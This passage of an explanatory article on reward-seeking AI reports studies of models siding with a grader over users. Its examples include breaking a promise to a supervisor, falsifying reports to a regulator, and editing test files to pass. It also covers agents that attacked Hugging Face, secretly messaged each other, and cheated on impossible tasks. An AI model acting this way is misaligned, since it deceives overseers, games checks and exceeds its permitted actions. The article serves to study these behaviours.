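Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, G is the grader, D is the other party, and R is the share of answers that contain f. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80 per cent of its answers and the second in 20 per cent, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a gap of −60, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero.

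To average results across many tests, the researchers compared odds instead of percentages, because a feature that is already very rare or very common can't change by many percentage points. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent multiplies the odds by about five, while a rise from 50 to 54 per cent hardly changes them.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, so they knew the right answer for each. On short Python tasks, the gaps pointed to the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader from the start. This is plausible, but it means the method's success is clearer for some parties than for others.

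### The grader gap during training

The researchers then measured four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the finished product. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over an invented European law as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the gap between them changed comparatively little.

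The rise may have occurred because later checkpoints remembered the documents better. The results for the other parties don't rule this out, because better memory would strengthen only a preference the model already had. Højmark and colleagues looked into this and several other explanations and found none that accounted for the rise. The rise was clear on the short tasks and on a test involving a promise, but results were mixed on two other sets, and the evidence comes from a single training run.

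The test involving a promise is more worrying than the tests of style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other learned the opposite about both.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
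| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it had learned from the documents. It apparently already acted as if finishing the task was what counted, and stopped acting that way when it learned otherwise. In the honest condition, the documents described leaders who wanted the task finished, so the model was not being honest to please its developers.

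The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator. Both tests resembled situations in the documents, which probably helped the model remember what it had learned. The researchers found that models often fail to recall such information in more complicated work, so these figures may not apply there.

### A model trained to exploit its tests

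If the gap measures a general tendency to follow the grader, training a model to exploit its rewards should widen it. Redwood Research had separately trained two models on coding tasks where only passing the tests counted, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared how each model and its original version chose between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks.

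| Model and comparison | Gap in the original model | Gap after training to exploit tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b, average over three other parties | 33 points | 86 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, grader against users | 29 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5, average over three other parties | 2 points | 15 points |
| Kimi K2.5, grader against users | 0 points | 7 points |

Editing a test file has nothing to do with how a programmer writes a list, and the documents never mentioned that trick. Yet the models' style became more sensitive to the grader's taste, which suggests that the training taught them something broader than the trick. The increase was much smaller for Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had developed a weaker tendency to exploit rewards. The same training method can therefore produce different amounts of reward-seeking in different models.

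Throughout the study, the model's behaviour followed its beliefs about the grader, not the written reward rule. The two copies came from the same checkpoint and had the same history of rewards, but they had learned from different documents about a fictional grader. One copy usually kept its promise and the other usually broke it. Predicting this difference required knowing which documents each copy had learned from, because someone who knew only the actual reward rule would have predicted the same conduct from both.

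The study leaves open why the models wanted to please the grader. They may have wanted approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to themselves. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by members of the same team, says the results fit both explanations but calls the first more likely for current models.

The researchers also warn that training a model on invented documents can teach it something unintended. In one experiment, they tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it forget its skills if it scored too well. The model sometimes concluded that this had already happened, and did badly because it thought it was no longer capable enough.

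### Agents with impossible tasks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. It based this conclusion largely on the agents' written reasoning.

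A fault in the test made the tasks impossible for many of the agents. These agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check. Anyone predicting the agents' behavior from the real scoring rule would therefore have expected them to hand in their answers and stop.

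Some agents also ran experiments to gather information for the group, even though doing so might make them fail their own task. A system that cares only about its own reward should not do this. Some of those agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose, but that doesn't explain why they helped. They may have hoped that the group would find a way to rescue their own scores. METR had to rely on AI tools to search the very large record, and it warns that these tools are often unreliable, so its account of the agents' motives is tentative.

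Among paid agents, those who can't reach a target honestly may have the most to gain from falsifying results. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar link between failing and cheating in three language models. They used everyday stories to find a pattern of internal activity associated with a task going badly. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, this pattern grew stronger in the steps before a model cheated. Weakening the pattern by a moderate amount reduced cheating in one model, Qwen, but weakening it too much led the agent to read failed tests as passes.

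The pattern is not a reliable sign that a model will cheat. In GPT-OSS, another of the models, it distinguished runs with cheating from honest successes but not from honest failures, so the model's internal state was much the same whether it cheated or simply failed. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) argues that research on AI cheating still lacks a theory of when and why models cheat. It uses theories from criminology to generate hypotheses, without claiming that machines are offenders.

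### Pay formula and reward rule

A reward rule, like a pay formula, rewards a measure of the work. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares flawed rewards in AI training with teaching to the test. If a program has to work for a million possible inputs but the grader tries the same 20 each time, a program that only lists the 20 correct answers gets full marks and is almost useless. Mallen reports that current AI systems sometimes write such programs. An outsider would have to see the tests to know which answers a model would copy, as with exams that repeat their questions.

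Thresholds should matter in a similar way. A reward of 1 for passing all 20 tests and 0 otherwise works like a lump-sum bonus. If a model's program passes 19 tests, faking the last one raises the reward from 0 to 1. If each test counted for a twentieth of the reward, faking one would add only 0.05.

For a reward-seeking AI system, the episode corresponds to the bonus period. Salespeople and executives also care about the next period, so they sometimes save a sale or some profit for it. A system that cares only about the current episode should do whatever raises its current score and save nothing for later. If researchers found a system holding back good work for a future episode, that would be evidence that it wanted something beyond its current reward.

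Tampering with a reward corresponds to falsifying a record. The models that edited their own test files did much the same as the Chicago teachers who changed answer sheets, and both were able to because they had access to the materials. Mallen expects that a reward-seeker would go further and overwrite the reward used in its training if it found a fault that let it, even if its work had failed every test.

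### Where the comparison weakens

Employees can usually read their contracts, although the Polish bank's managers had to guess how the bank set their targets. A model has to infer its reward rule from what earned reward in training and what people have written about graders. It may infer the wrong rule, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. Developers could describe the rule to the model, and Mallen recommends doing so truthfully. But a model that has often seen false descriptions in tests has reason to doubt a true one.

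A salesperson who collects a bonus for rushed deals keeps roughly the same patience and dislike of effort, and forecasts of how staff would respond to a new pay plan relied on that stability. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the model itself, so a model trained under a new reward rule may develop different goals. The grader gap in the o3 run grew in this way. Measurements of a model under the old rule may therefore be a poor guide to the same model after retraining.

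Employees have friends, savings, a reputation and a conscience, and predictions based on pay often failed because of these. The New York teachers, for example, raised pupils' marks without any bonus for doing so. A pure reward-seeker would have none of these influences and should be easier to predict. But Mallen expects real systems to have mixed motives, and Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking can depend on the situation. A model might take graders into account when it writes code but hardly at all in ordinary conversation.

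The law also restrains people. Most teachers and executives know that they can lose a career, money or freedom. A court can't imprison a model. Its developers can retrain or withdraw it, but that threat deters only a system that cares about its own future. Such a system would also have a reason to hide its motives, so the threat may work best on the systems that developers find hardest to identify.

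Researchers can copy a model, give each copy a different belief and compare what the copies do. An employer can randomly assign staff to two bonus plans, but can't observe the same person under both at once.

Designers are less well placed to know what a model can do. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to exchange messages, which some used to plan the attack. A newer model may find actions that neither its designers nor an older model thought of. Carroll's guarantee against unknown actions helps little here, because a model that can change its own score can raise it without producing anything.
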